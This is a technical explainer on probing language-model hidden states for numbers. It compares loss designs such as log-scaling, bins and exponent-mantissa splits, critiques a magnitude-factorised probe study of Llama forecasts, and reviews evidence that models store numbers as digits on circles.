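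Choosing *c* is the same as choosing units, and it can decide a result. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, repeated the analyses of recent economics papers that had used arcsinh, a function similar to the signed logarithm, to estimate how much a policy changes an outcome that is sometimes zero. In half of the papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than its original size. ln(1 + y) gave similar results. The same problem can affect a probe whose labels include zeros, so a report of its score should give the units and the constant.

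Log-scaling also changes which prediction is best when the value is uncertain. Suppose the hidden state narrows a value down to 1 or 100, with equal probability. Under raw squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 50.5. On a base-10 log scale, the two possibilities become 0 and 2, so the best prediction is 1. Converting it back gives 10, the geometric mean.

This can make a good log-trained probe look useless. On raw values, predicting 10 gives a mean squared error of 4,090.5, against 2,450.25 for predicting 50.5, so the R² for 10 is −0.67. A good probe trained on raw values can also look useless on the log scale, where predicting 50.5 gives an R² of −0.49. Neither score shows that the hidden state lacks information, because each prediction is the best possible under its own loss.

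The gap can be wider in real data. *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction* (Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2020) measured how well a constant guess predicts the numbers in financial news, which ranged from 1 to about 10¹⁵. Guessing the mean of the training data was off by 7.69 powers of ten on average, compared with 1.88 for the median.

The median also has the advantage that its logarithm is the median of the logarithms, because taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) explains that predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The best prediction is therefore the same whether a probe is trained with absolute error on logarithms or on raw values, but training on logarithms gives much less weight to errors for large values.

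Percentage error, |prediction − y| / y, favours low predictions, even though it seems like a simpler way to treat all sizes equally. When 1 and 100 are equally likely, the best prediction under this loss is 1. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reports that percentage error is very widely used in business forecasting.

Scores based on probability need a further correction. A probe that predicts the logarithm of a value assigns a lower probability density to the value itself, because each unit on the log scale covers a wide range of raw values. *SabreAgent* (2026), a paper on inventory control, proves that omitting this correction gives models trained on ln(1 + y) an advantage of ln(1 + y) nats per observation, or about 13 bits for a value of 8,000. Without the correction, a log-trained probe could appear to extract far more information than a raw-value probe from the same hidden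 states.

### Logarithmic bins

A probe can also choose among ranges of values. With logarithmic bins, the top of each range is a fixed multiple of the bottom, for example 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. The probe gives each bin a probability and is trained with cross-entropy loss.

The loss of a class-based probe depends on the probabilities it assigns to the bins, not on the numbers in them, so large values no longer dominate the loss. A linear probe also computes a separate weighted sum for each bin, so it can read encodings that a single weighted sum would miss. If the value could be either 1 or 100, the probe can assign 50% to each instead of predicting one number in between.

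*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) compared two linear probes on frozen language models. Each tried to predict an object's typical mass, length or price from the hidden state for a sentence such as "The dog is heavy". One probe predicted the logarithm of the object's median value, and the other chose among 12 logarithmic buckets. A baseline predicted the overall distribution of the training data for every object.

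| Choosing the right bucket | Baseline | BERT, log output | BERT, 12 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24% | 24% | 42% |
| Mass | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Price | 24% | 19% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues would have found no sign of length or price in BERT if they had used only the logarithmic output, because that probe did no better than the baseline. The bucket probe detected both. But the two probes differed in their training data as well as their output. The bucket probe learned from the full range of values recorded for each object, while the logarithmic probe learned only from the median, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to this extra information.

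The order also reversed on other tasks. When the probes judged which of two objects was larger or heavier, for example, the logarithmic output was right 71% of the time with BERT and the bucket output 49%. The logarithmic output also picked the right bucket more often for a set of consumer prices (25% against 14%), although the bucket output matched the full distribution of prices better.

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins. If the true value is 10, it penalizes probability placed on 100 as much as the same probability placed on 1,000, as Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*. They also show that perfect probabilities can produce a bad prediction if the researcher converts them to a single number in the wrong way. For example, if a probe correctly gives 1 a probability of 60% and 100 a probability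 of 40%, the most likely value is 1, but the mean, 40.6, has the lowest expected squared error.

Their solution is to train on the squared difference between the true value and the mean of the predicted distribution. This outperformed standard cross-entropy training on several text tasks. But when values differ greatly in size, the largest ones again dominate the loss unless the bins and targets are on a log scale.

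The number of bins also matters. Bins one power of ten wide leave an error of up to a factor of 3.2, even if the probe always picks the right bin and the researcher uses its midpoint on the log scale. Narrower bins are more precise but contain fewer examples. Song and Bahri (2025) calculated this trade-off for estimating a smooth distribution in *Decoding-based Regression*. Doubling the number of bins divides the error due to bin width by four but doubles the error due to having few examples per bin. In their test with 16,384 examples, about 32 bins worked best.

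*LimiX-2* (2026), a model for structured data, uses 5,000 ordered bins instead of its predecessor's squared error. A probing study usually has too little data to train a probe with that many bins. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe with 5,000 bins has about 20 million parameters, and a dataset like the 800 sums that Sun and colleagues used would leave most bins empty.

With hard class boundaries, a nearly exact reading can also count as wrong. If bins begin at powers of ten, a probe that reads 9.99 as 10.01 has chosen the wrong class, even though 10.01 and 99 belong to the same one.

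### Two-hot and smoothed bins

Two-hot labels remove the sharp boundary by dividing each value between the two nearest bin positions. For a value *y* between positions a and b, the label is

weight on a = (b − y) / (b − a)
weight on b = (y − a) / (b − a)

With positions at 10 and 100, the value 50 gets a weight of 0.56 on 10 and 0.44 on 100, so the weighted average is 50. The loss is the cross-entropy between these weights and the predicted probabilities.

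Hafner and colleagues used two-hot labels with positions spaced exponentially from about −485 million to 485 million. Their system, Dreamer, outputs the probability-weighted average of the raw positions, so if 1 and 100 are equally likely, it returns 50.5 rather than their geometric mean, 10. The labels keep the mean as the target without letting large values dominate training. However, the output is sensitive to small errors, since a misplaced probability of 0.1% on the highest position shifts the average by about 485,000. Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, but that success also depended on many other parts of the system.

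Smoothed bins spread each label more widely. HL-Gauss, used in *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024), places a bell curve over the true value and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls inside it. With the paper's usual setting, a value in the middle of a bin gives that bin about 50%, each neighbour 23% and each of the next two 2%. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it penalises a prediction in a neighbouring bin less than one far away. If the bell curve lies on the log scale, 9.99 and 10.01 receive nearly identical labels. The method adds one setting, the width of the curve, and loses detail if the curve is too wide.

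Farebrother and colleagues tested these labels on networks that estimate future rewards. HL-Gauss performed about 30% better than squared error on Atari games in one large architecture and 67% better on a simulated robot task. Two-hot labels did worse than squared error on 60 Atari games, so using bins is not enough to explain the gains. The form of the output is not enough either, because a network that gave probabilities over bins but trained with squared error on their average did no better than an ordinary one.

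These gains may not carry over to probes. HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally when the games had no randomness, and HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage when the network estimated the value of a fixed strategy instead of one that kept changing. A probe's hidden states and labels are also fixed. Smoothing still solves the boundary problem, and *From Regression to Classification* (2025) applies it outside reinforcement learning, to predict the energies of groups of atoms.

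### Exponent plus mantissa

Scientific notation writes 8,000 as 8 × 10³. The 3 is the exponent and the 8 is the mantissa. A model can predict the two separately, with a class for the exponent and a number for the mantissa. The loss has the form

loss = −log P(e) + λ · (m − m̂)²

where P(e) is the probability of the correct exponent, m is the true mantissa, m̂ is the prediction and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part finds the right power of ten and the second adds the precision that wide bins lack. Since the mantissa always has the same range, a 10% error on 0.02 costs the same as a 10% error on 2,000.

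Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick used this loss in 2020 to fill in missing numbers in text. One earlier model had predicted only the exponent, while another had predicted the full number but used only the text before it. Their model predicted an exponent and then a mantissa specific to that exponent. They compared it with a model trained with absolute error to predict the logarithm. The table gives each model's average error in powers of ten and the share of exponents it predicted correctly.

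| Numbers from | Error, log output | Error, exponent + mantissa | Right exponent, log output | Right exponent, exponent + mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.57 | 0.50 | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| Dollar amounts in the news | 1.04 | 0.91 | 43.6% | 56.9% |
| Academic papers | 0.374 | 0.385 | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The split output found the right exponent more often in all three datasets, which is partly expected because its loss rewards doing so. Its average error was lower for news but slightly higher for academic papers. Training also adjusted BERT, so the results measure how well each output form works with a whole network, not how much each can recover from frozen hidden states. Piskorz and colleagues later used the same split in a probe.

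An output split into exponent and mantissa has its own boundary problem near powers of ten. The number 9.99 has exponent 0 and mantissa 9.99, while 10.01 has exponent 1 and mantissa 1.001. If a probe predicts one mantissa for all exponents and cannot tell the two numbers apart, its best mantissa is about 5.5, and it reads a value near 10 as either 5.5 or 55. Predicting a separate mantissa for each exponent avoids this, but each prediction is then trained only on examples with that exponent. Zero has no exponent and needs its own class, and negative numbers need a sign.

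More recent systems write a number as a sequence of symbols for its sign, exponent and mantissa. In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), 72.5 becomes a plus sign, the exponent −1 and the digits 7, 2 and 5, which stand for 725 × 10⁻¹. The loss is the sum of the symbols' cross-entropies. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes this kind of output as binning in several steps, where each symbol narrows the range left by the one before. Three steps with ten choices each can distinguish 1,000 bins. The targets need no normalisation.

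Song and Bahri compared outputs written as symbols with a single number trained by squared error, and found nearly equal results on standard test functions. On functions with five inputs, the rank correlation with the true values was 89.6 out of 100 for the symbols and 89.1 for the single number. With 20 inputs, it was 86.1 for the symbols and 86.8 for the single number. On real datasets, the symbols did better in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin, and they usually also did better than a histogram with one bin per class.

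Their main weakness is that a mistake in one early symbol can change the result enormously. If the exponent comes out as 8 instead of 3, 8,000 becomes 800 million, and one such error can ruin an average over many samples. Song and Bahri reduced these errors by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote for every symbol. The median of the samples is also less sensitive to such errors than the average.

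The code model is closer to a probe than the others because its encoder, the part that reads the input, stays frozen. But the part that writes the number is itself a transformer, so if such an output succeeded where a linear probe failed, a researcher would have to check the result with a control task.

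## The magnitude-factorised probe compared with baseline MLPs

A probe on frozen hidden states can also use the split into exponent and mantissa. Piskorz and colleagues presented such a probe, which they call magnitude-factorised, at ICLR 2026. They compared it with two versions of a baseline MLP that read the same hidden states, so their results give some idea of how much a numerical probe's error depends on its design.

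### Forecasts read before the first digit

Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, writes each digit of a number as a separate token. The numbers 340 and 3.40 both begin with a 3, and their size becomes clear only later, when the model writes a decimal point or another digit. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the first token is usually a zero or a minus sign, which reveals little about the value. Piskorz and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden states contain the whole number before the model writes any of it.

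Piskorz and colleagues gave the model series of numbers separated by commas and had it predict the next number. The series came from seven functions, including sine waves and random noise. They stretched and shifted the curves, added noise, and cut out pieces of 3 to 40 numbers. Four datasets had values with magnitudes up to 1, 10, 1,000 and 10,000. A combined dataset held about 66,000 series, balanced across powers of ten.

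The three targets came from the model's own answers, whether or not those answers were right. Two were the mean and median of 100 randomly sampled answers for each series. The third was the greedy answer, which the model gives by always choosing the most likely token.

The greedy answer was the hardest of the three to read. Piskorz and colleagues suggest this is because it is a by-product of writing a number token by token. The greedy answer can also change abruptly. Suppose the model will answer either −0.3 or 0.3 and gives the minus sign a probability of 51%, so the greedy answer is −0.3. If that probability falls to 49%, the greedy answer jumps to 0.3, while the mean moves only from −0.006 to 0.006. A probe would have to detect a tiny change in the hidden state to get the greedy answer right.

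The probe's input was the hidden state of the final comma at each of the last eight layers, joined into one list of 32,768 activations. Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes on single layers from 16 to 32. The last layers were the most useful for the greedy answer, though the differences were small, and layer 30 was the best for the mean. Joining several layers clearly improved the results, but this could be partly because it gave the probe eight times as many input weights.

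### The two networks and their training

The first network classifies the target's order of magnitude, which is

m(y) = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so 340 has order 2 and −0.034 has order −2. The network assigns a probability to each order in a fixed list, which starts at −3 and goes up to 4 for the largest numbers.

The second network predicts the scaled value, which is the target divided by its power of ten. Its inputs are the same 32,768 activations and a power of ten. For each order k it returns a number r_k, which gives the prediction r_k · 10^k. Since r_k can be negative, the probe needs no special rule for negative targets. Both networks are MLPs with one hidden layer of 512 units.

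Training has two phases. In the first, the value network stays frozen while the classifier learns to minimise the cross-entropy:

order loss = average of −ln p(m)

Here p(m) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct order. In the second phase, the classifier stays frozen and the value network minimises a squared error:

value loss = average of (r_m̂ − y / 10^m)²

In this formula, m is the correct order and m̂ is the order to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. Piskorz and colleagues found that training in two phases worked better than training both networks together, but give no figures for the difference.

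When the classifier predicts the wrong order of magnitude, the formula trains the value network to give a wrong prediction. For example, a target of 0.095 has order −2 and a scaled value of 9.5. If the classifier predicts order −1, the formula still trains the value network to output 9.5 for that order, which gives a prediction of 0.95, ten times too large. Dividing the target by the predicted power of ten would instead train the network to output 0.95, giving the correct prediction of 0.095. Piskorz and colleagues describe the second version in words, but their formula is the first. The two agree whenever the classifier is correct, which was more than 90% of the time on the combined dataset.

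To make a prediction, the probe takes the three most likely orders and adds up their predictions, each multiplied by its probability:

ŷ = sum of p_k · r_k · 10^k over the three most likely orders

Suppose the target is −340. Its order is 2 and its scaled value is −3.4. The table shows a possible output of the two networks.

| Order k | Probability p_k | Scaled value r_k | r_k · 10^k | Contribution |
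|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | −3.5 | −350 | −315.0 |
| 1 | 0.080 | −6.0 | −60 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 0.015 | −1.2 | −1,200 | −18.0 |

The prediction is −337.8, within 1% of the target. For this example, the order loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the value loss is (−3.5 + 3.4)² = 0.01. The sum omits the remaining probability of 0.005, which belongs to other orders.

Averaging reduces the effect of a close decision between two orders, but it also lets an unlikely order distort the result. If r_3 were −9 instead of −1.2, the prediction would be about −455, even though order 3 has a probability of only 1.5%. The value loss for a training example includes only the scaled value for the most likely order, so training does not directly correct the other two scaled values in the average.

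### How much the design changed the error

Piskorz and colleagues compared the probes only on the dataset with values between −1 and 1. One baseline MLP learned the raw values and the other used log-scaling. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Target | Magnitude-factorised probe | MLP, raw values | MLP, log-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
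| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The magnitude-factorised probe's error was 41%, 33% and 42% lower than that of the better MLP in each row. Log-scaling made almost no difference for the mean and median, but raised the error for the greedy answer by more than half.

The gap looks larger in these percentages than it does on other scales. Always predicting the training average gives an error of 0.273 for the greedy answer. Relative to that baseline, R² is about 0.95 for the magnitude-factorised probe, 0.91 for the MLP on raw values and 0.85 for the MLP with log-scaling. For the mean and median, R² is about 0.98 for the magnitude-factorised probe and 0.96 for both MLPs. All three probes recovered most of the variation in the model's answers.

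The average of each series is a harder baseline to beat, because anyone can calculate it from the prompt alone. Its error is 0.065 for the greedy answer. The magnitude-factorised probe removed 77% of that error, the raw-value MLP 61% and the log-scaled MLP 38%. For the mean and median, the series average has errors of about 0.035 and 0.041, roughly four times those of the MLPs. Every MLP therefore used information in the hidden states beyond the general level of the series.

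Piskorz and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a negative finding with one architecture need not mean that the information is absent. This is logically correct, but none of the probes they compared produced a negative finding. A researcher who trained only the worst one would still have concluded that the hidden states contain the model's forecast. The choice of probe could have changed that conclusion only if the researcher had set a strict threshold in advance. With a required R² of 0.9, for example, the log-scaled MLP would have failed on the greedy answer and the other two would have passed. The four probes that Sun and colleagues trained on Gemma are better evidence for the warning about negative findings, because one of them missed a digit that the others could read.

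### Why log-scaling did not help

Piskorz and colleagues argue that raw squared error and log-scaling both fail to provide stable gradients (the quantities used to update each weight during training), and that both favour the largest values. Raw squared error does favour them, but log-scaling does not, because it penalises an error by a given factor equally for large and small values. If log-scaling misdirected the MLP's training, it did so by giving small values too much weight for a comparison scored by raw squared error.

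Neglecting small values does not explain the raw-value MLP's higher error either. If the MLP was trained on the usual squared error, it was trained on the same measure that Piskorz and colleagues used to compare the probes, so neglecting errors that hardly affect the loss would hardly affect the comparison. A large enough MLP with enough data and good training would reach the lowest possible error on this measure. The raw-value MLP's higher error must therefore come from its size, its data or its training. The magnitude-factorised probe may have been more precise for values between 0.1 and 1, or made fewer large mistakes for values close to zero. Separate errors for each power of ten would show which, but the comparison gives only overall averages.

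Uncertainty may explain why log-scaling hurt predictions only for the greedy answer. When several values are possible, a log-trained probe learns to predict their geometric mean instead of their mean. If 0.05 and 0.8 are equally likely, predicting the geometric mean raises the raw squared error by 36%, but if the values are 0.4 and 0.5, the difference hardly matters. The greedy answer was the least predictable target, so log-scaling should hurt its predictions most.

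The treatment of negative numbers could also have contributed to the poor greedy result. The values ran from −1 to 1, so log-scaling needed a special rule, but Piskorz and colleagues do not state which rule they used. With the symlog function, a small error near 1 counts a quarter as much as the same error near 0, so training would differ little from training on raw values. Dividing the values by 0.001 before applying symlog would change training much more. Mistaking −0.01 for 0.01 would then count as much as predicting 0.003 for a target of 0.5. The result is evidence against one unspecified version of log-scaling, and another might have done better.

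Log-scaling has worked well on hidden states in another probing study, so it does not fail on them in general. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on base-2 logarithms and recovered numbers well from several language models. A linear classifier also identified the larger of two numbers with over 90% accuracy, although the models themselves did so only 50% to 70% of the time when asked. However, these numbers were in the prompt, which makes them easier to recover than a forecast.

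### Whether the baseline was fair

The MLPs and the two networks in the magnitude-factorised probe had the same hidden width, 512 units, and the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Each of the probe's networks has about 17 million weights, so the probe has twice as many weights as an MLP. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units would have been a closer match. Piskorz and colleagues also report no separate tuning for the MLPs, and a learning rate that suits one design may not suit another.

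Regularisation, which discourages a probe from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, may matter even more. Training used 80% of about 18,000 series, so even a single MLP had more than 1,000 weights for each training example. The listed settings for the magnitude-factorised probe include a strong penalty on large weights, but they also multiply the value loss by 50. For targets between 0.1 and 1, dividing by the power of ten multiplies the squared error by another 100. An error in the value network therefore counts 5,000 times as much relative to the penalty as the same error would in an MLP with an equal penalty and no multiplier. Such an MLP might have performed worse simply because the penalty kept its weights too close to zero. Piskorz and colleagues do not give the MLPs' penalty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

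The paper also reports no repeated runs for this comparison, and a few bad predictions could have influenced it. The test set had about 1,800 series. On the greedy answer, the raw-value MLP's total squared error was about 19 higher than the magnitude-factorised probe's, a gap that thirty predictions off by 0.8 would produce. For the mean, nine such predictions would be enough. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether such errors are typical of the MLP.

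The comparison covers one language model and the narrowest of the four ranges. Piskorz and colleagues present this range as an easy case in which their probe already did better. The probe's advantage may well be larger when values run from 0.001 to 10,000, the range it was designed for, but they give no MLP results for that range. The design seems to have helped, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the output form from the effects of extra weights, regularisation and two-phase training.

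### Whether the probe reads the forecast or makes its own

Like any flexible probe, the magnitude-factorised probe might itself compute the value. With 34 million weights, it could perhaps learn to continue a sine wave from the earlier numbers instead of reading an answer the model had already computed.

Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with both the true next value and the model's answer. The probe trained on the mean had an error of 0.0562 against the true value, close to the model's own 0.0555. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, had an error of 0.0717. The probe's error against the model's mean answer was 0.0061, so its predictions were much closer to the model's answer than to the true value.

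This is what we would expect if the probe reads the model's forecast, but it could also arise because the true values contain unpredictable random noise, so any two good forecasts can be closer to each other than to the truth. A stronger test would be to train the same kind of probe on the plain series of numbers, or on hidden states from an untrained copy of Llama. If either probe did equally well, we would not need to assume that the trained model had prepared the answer.

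*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) includes one control that Piskorz and colleagues do not report. This study of number series trained linear probes on 4,500 examples and compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes could read the difference between the last number and the next one well across the layers, but the last number became harder to read in later layers. Shuffled labels help expose mistakes in the test, such as training examples that also appear in the held-out set. They cannot detect a probe that computes its own answer, because even a very powerful probe cannot predict shuffled labels for new series.

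The question matters less if the aim is to save computing time. On a fast graphics processor, Llama took 1.59 seconds to generate one number, while the probe took 0.034 seconds to produce an estimate, including the time to compute the hidden states. The probe's forecasts were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

### Results on other models

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the main experiments on four more models, whose tokenisers do not split every number into single digits. The table gives the magnitude-factorised probe's mean squared error on values between −1 and 1.

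| Model | Mean | Median | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

The greedy answer was the hardest target to predict in every model, with an R² between 0.92 and 0.95. The error for the median was about twice as high in the four newer models as in Llama-2-7B. These results show that the probe works with different tokenisers, but not whether its advantage over baseline MLPs carries over, because they include no such baselines.

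### Reading how uncertain the model is

A second kind of magnitude-factorised probe estimates how spread out the model's answers are. It predicts seven quantiles. A quantile is a value that a given share of the answers fall below, so 95% of them fall below the 0.95 quantile. The range between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles is called a 90% interval because it should contain 90% of the answers.

For each quantile, the probe has one output for the order of magnitude and another for the scaled value. The value part uses the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled answer y, this is

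loss = max(τ · (y − q), (1 − τ) · (q − y))

At τ = 0.95, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.95, while one that is 1 too high has a loss of only 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 95% of the answers lie below the prediction. Piskorz and colleagues applied this loss to all 100 sampled answers for each series, after dividing the answers by the quantile's power of ten. They trained both parts of the probe together because training in two phases brought no clear improvement here.

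On the four synthetic datasets, the predicted 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53% of Llama-2-7B's answers, and the 90% intervals contained about 91%. These figures do not prove that the probe can distinguish a certain answer from an uncertain one. A probe that ignored the hidden state could also capture 90% of the answers on average by predicting the same sufficiently wide interval for every series.

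Better evidence would come from comparing the spread series by series. Piskorz and colleagues did this for the interquartile range, the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles. They divided the predicted range by the predicted median and the true range by the true median, and found a strong correlation between the two ratios. But dividing by the median can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose the probe predicts a range of 0.2 for every series, while the true ranges vary between 0.1 and 0.4. If the medians vary between 0.001 and 1 and the probe predicts them correctly, both ratios will be large for small medians and small for large ones, so they will correlate even though the predicted range is the same for every series.

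For values between −1 and 1, the probe's average absolute error was 0.05 for the median, about 0.15 for the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, and about 0.6 for the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. The probe was therefore much better at reading the centre of the model's answers than their extremes. Some of the error at the extremes comes from the labels, because extreme quantiles are harder to estimate from 100 samples when only two or three answers lie beyond each of them.

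### Transfer to real data

Piskorz and colleagues then collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, such as air passenger numbers and births in the United States. The model's answers ranged in size from 10⁻³ to 10¹³. The table shows how many of these answers fell within the predicted 90% intervals after three kinds of training.

| Training data | Answers inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
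| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

The probe did well when it had trained on other series from the same datasets. It did worse on real datasets it had not trained on, and worst when it had trained only on synthetic series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the large differences in size are the main reason.

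The probe's design makes this likely. Its list of orders comes from the training data, so a probe trained on the synthetic series has no order above 4. To predict 3 million, it would have to output a scaled value of at least 300, although nearly all the scaled values in its training were between 1 and 10 in size. The probe would miss the number even if Llama represented it accurately.

The length of the series made less difference. A probe trained only on series of 10 to 20 numbers gave slightly less accurate intervals for shorter and longer series than a probe trained on series of 3 to 40 numbers.

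## Probes that fit numbers stored as digits, circles and waves

The magnitude-factorised probe splits a number into a power of ten and a scaled value. A language model may represent numbers differently, for example by storing each digit as a point on a circle. A probe built to find one quantity along a line can then miss a number that the hidden state encodes exactly.

### Two digits on two circles

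Suppose a model stores the numbers 0 to 99 in four activations. If t is the tens digit and u is the units digit, the activations are

cos(36°·t), sin(36°·t), cos(36°·u), sin(36°·u)

The first two activations place the tens digit on a circle, and the other two do the same for the units digit. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 lies next to 0.

A circular probe reads each digit by dividing the angle of that digit's point, in degrees, by 36. For the number 47, the angles are 144 and 252 degrees, which give 4 and 7. A linear probe that scores each possible digit also works. If the score for digit k is cos(36°·k) times the first activation plus sin(36°·k) times the second, the correct tens digit scores 1 and every other digit scores 0.81 or less. Both probes read all 100 numbers correctly.

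A linear probe that outputs the number itself does much worse. Take a single digit d first. Its mean is 4.5 and its variance is 8.25. Its covariance is −0.5 with the cosine and −1.539 with the sine, and each of these activations has a variance of 0.5. The sine and cosine are uncorrelated, so each slope is simply the covariance divided by the variance:

d̂ = 4.5 − cos(36°·d) − 3.078 · sin(36°·d)

This fit explains (0.5² + 1.539²) / 0.5, or about 5.24, of the variance of 8.25, so R² is about 0.63. The table gives the predictions.

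| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The probe can predict the same value for digits far apart on the circle, such as 0 and 4, when they lie equally far along its one direction.

The two digits vary independently, so the best prediction for the whole number is ten times the tens prediction plus the units prediction. R² is again 0.63. The numbers 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, of which the probe leaves 304 unexplained. Its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 17, compared with 29 for always guessing the mean. The probe predicts 38.5 for 0, 4, 40 and 44. Its closest predictions, for 40 and 59, are off by 1.5, so rounding its output never gives the right number.

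With three digits, R² stays at 0.63 and the typical error rises to about 174. A researcher who used only this probe would conclude that the hidden state contains a rough estimate of the number, although it contains every digit.

### A precise logarithm that misses the number

A probe can miss much of a number even when its R² is close to 1. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave 9,000 addition questions to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The two numbers in each question had the same length, and there were 1,000 questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. Linear probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number because the raw values varied too widely for a stable fit.

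The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms in every layer, and R² was high. But in every layer, the probes came within 1% of the number less than half the time.

These results are compatible because the numbers span nine powers of ten. A probe that read only how many digits each number had would have an R² of about 0.99 on the log scale, with a typical error of a factor of 1.8. Even an R² of 0.9999 would leave a typical error of about 6%. If those errors followed a bell curve, only 13% of the predictions would be within 1% of the true value.

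Length seems to explain much of what the probes read in the first layer. That layer's predictions for numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands, as if the probe could barely tell them apart. Predictions from the middle layers were much closer to the true values. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number of the same length as the two numbers in the question. The errors were consistently larger for the random number, so the hidden states hold more information about the numbers in the question than their length.

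They also trained an MLP with 256 hidden units on the same logarithms to test whether a linear probe was enough. The MLP did not clearly outperform the linear probe, and they concluded that the models encode numbers linearly or almost linearly. They left open the possibility of a more complicated code, perhaps one like the floating-point format that computers use.

The MLP's failure to do better does not show that the linear probe had read everything. For a model with seven billion weights, the MLP had about a million weights and only 7,200 training examples. An MLP can in principle turn circular digits into a value, but the loss hardly rewarded recovering exact digits. The target was the number's logarithm, which depends almost entirely on the number's length and first few digits. Changing the last digit of a ten-digit number moves the logarithm by about a billionth or less.

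The interventions by Zhu and colleagues already suggested that Mistral stores numbers as digits. The model correctly answered that 5678 + 1234 is 6912. Zhu and colleagues then replaced its hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the hidden state at the same position in a run on 9999 + 1234. The table shows the results at layer 8.

| Digit replaced | New answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
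| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A probe can read a number's full value from the hidden state at its last digit. But replacing the state at the 8 in 5678 changed only the last digit. If the model had used the full value, the replacement would have turned 5678 into 9999.

In another experiment, the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states of six consecutive layers. The model then gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases, so the direction does affect the answer. But any increase counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 rose from 6,455 to 12,515. This is better evidence that the direction encodes approximate size than that it encodes exact values.

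### Reading each digit separately

Arithmetic mistakes also suggest that language models store numbers as digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that added approximate values would more often miss by a small amount.

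The model showed a similar pattern when it compared two numbers. It chose the wrong one 6% of the time when they differed only in the units digit, 3% for the tens digit and 8% for the hundreds digit, although a difference in the hundreds is much larger.

Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit. For a digit d in base b, the target was the point

(cos(360°·d/b), sin(360°·d/b))

The probe computes two weighted sums of the activations, one for each coordinate, and training minimises the squared distance to the target. The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. The numbers up to 2,000 were split into 1,800 for training and 200 for testing, and a number counted as correct only if every digit was right.

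In base 10, the probes read an average of 91% of the test numbers from Llama 3 8B and 92% from Mistral 7B across the third and later layers. In base 2,000, where each number is a single digit, they read less than 1%.

The second test is far stricter than the first, because the angle can be off by only 0.09 degrees in base 2,000, compared with up to 18 degrees for each digit in base 10. A probe could place every number in roughly the right part of the circle and still fail. So the result rules out a precise circle for the whole number, but not an approximate code for its size.

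The other small bases are a fairer comparison. Numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits in bases 9, 10 and 11, and the limits on the angle are similar. Yet accuracy was at most about 20% in most bases other than 10. It was higher in base 5, but still well below base 10. The models' tokenisers cannot fully explain the higher accuracy in base 10, because Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, while Mistral has one for each digit.

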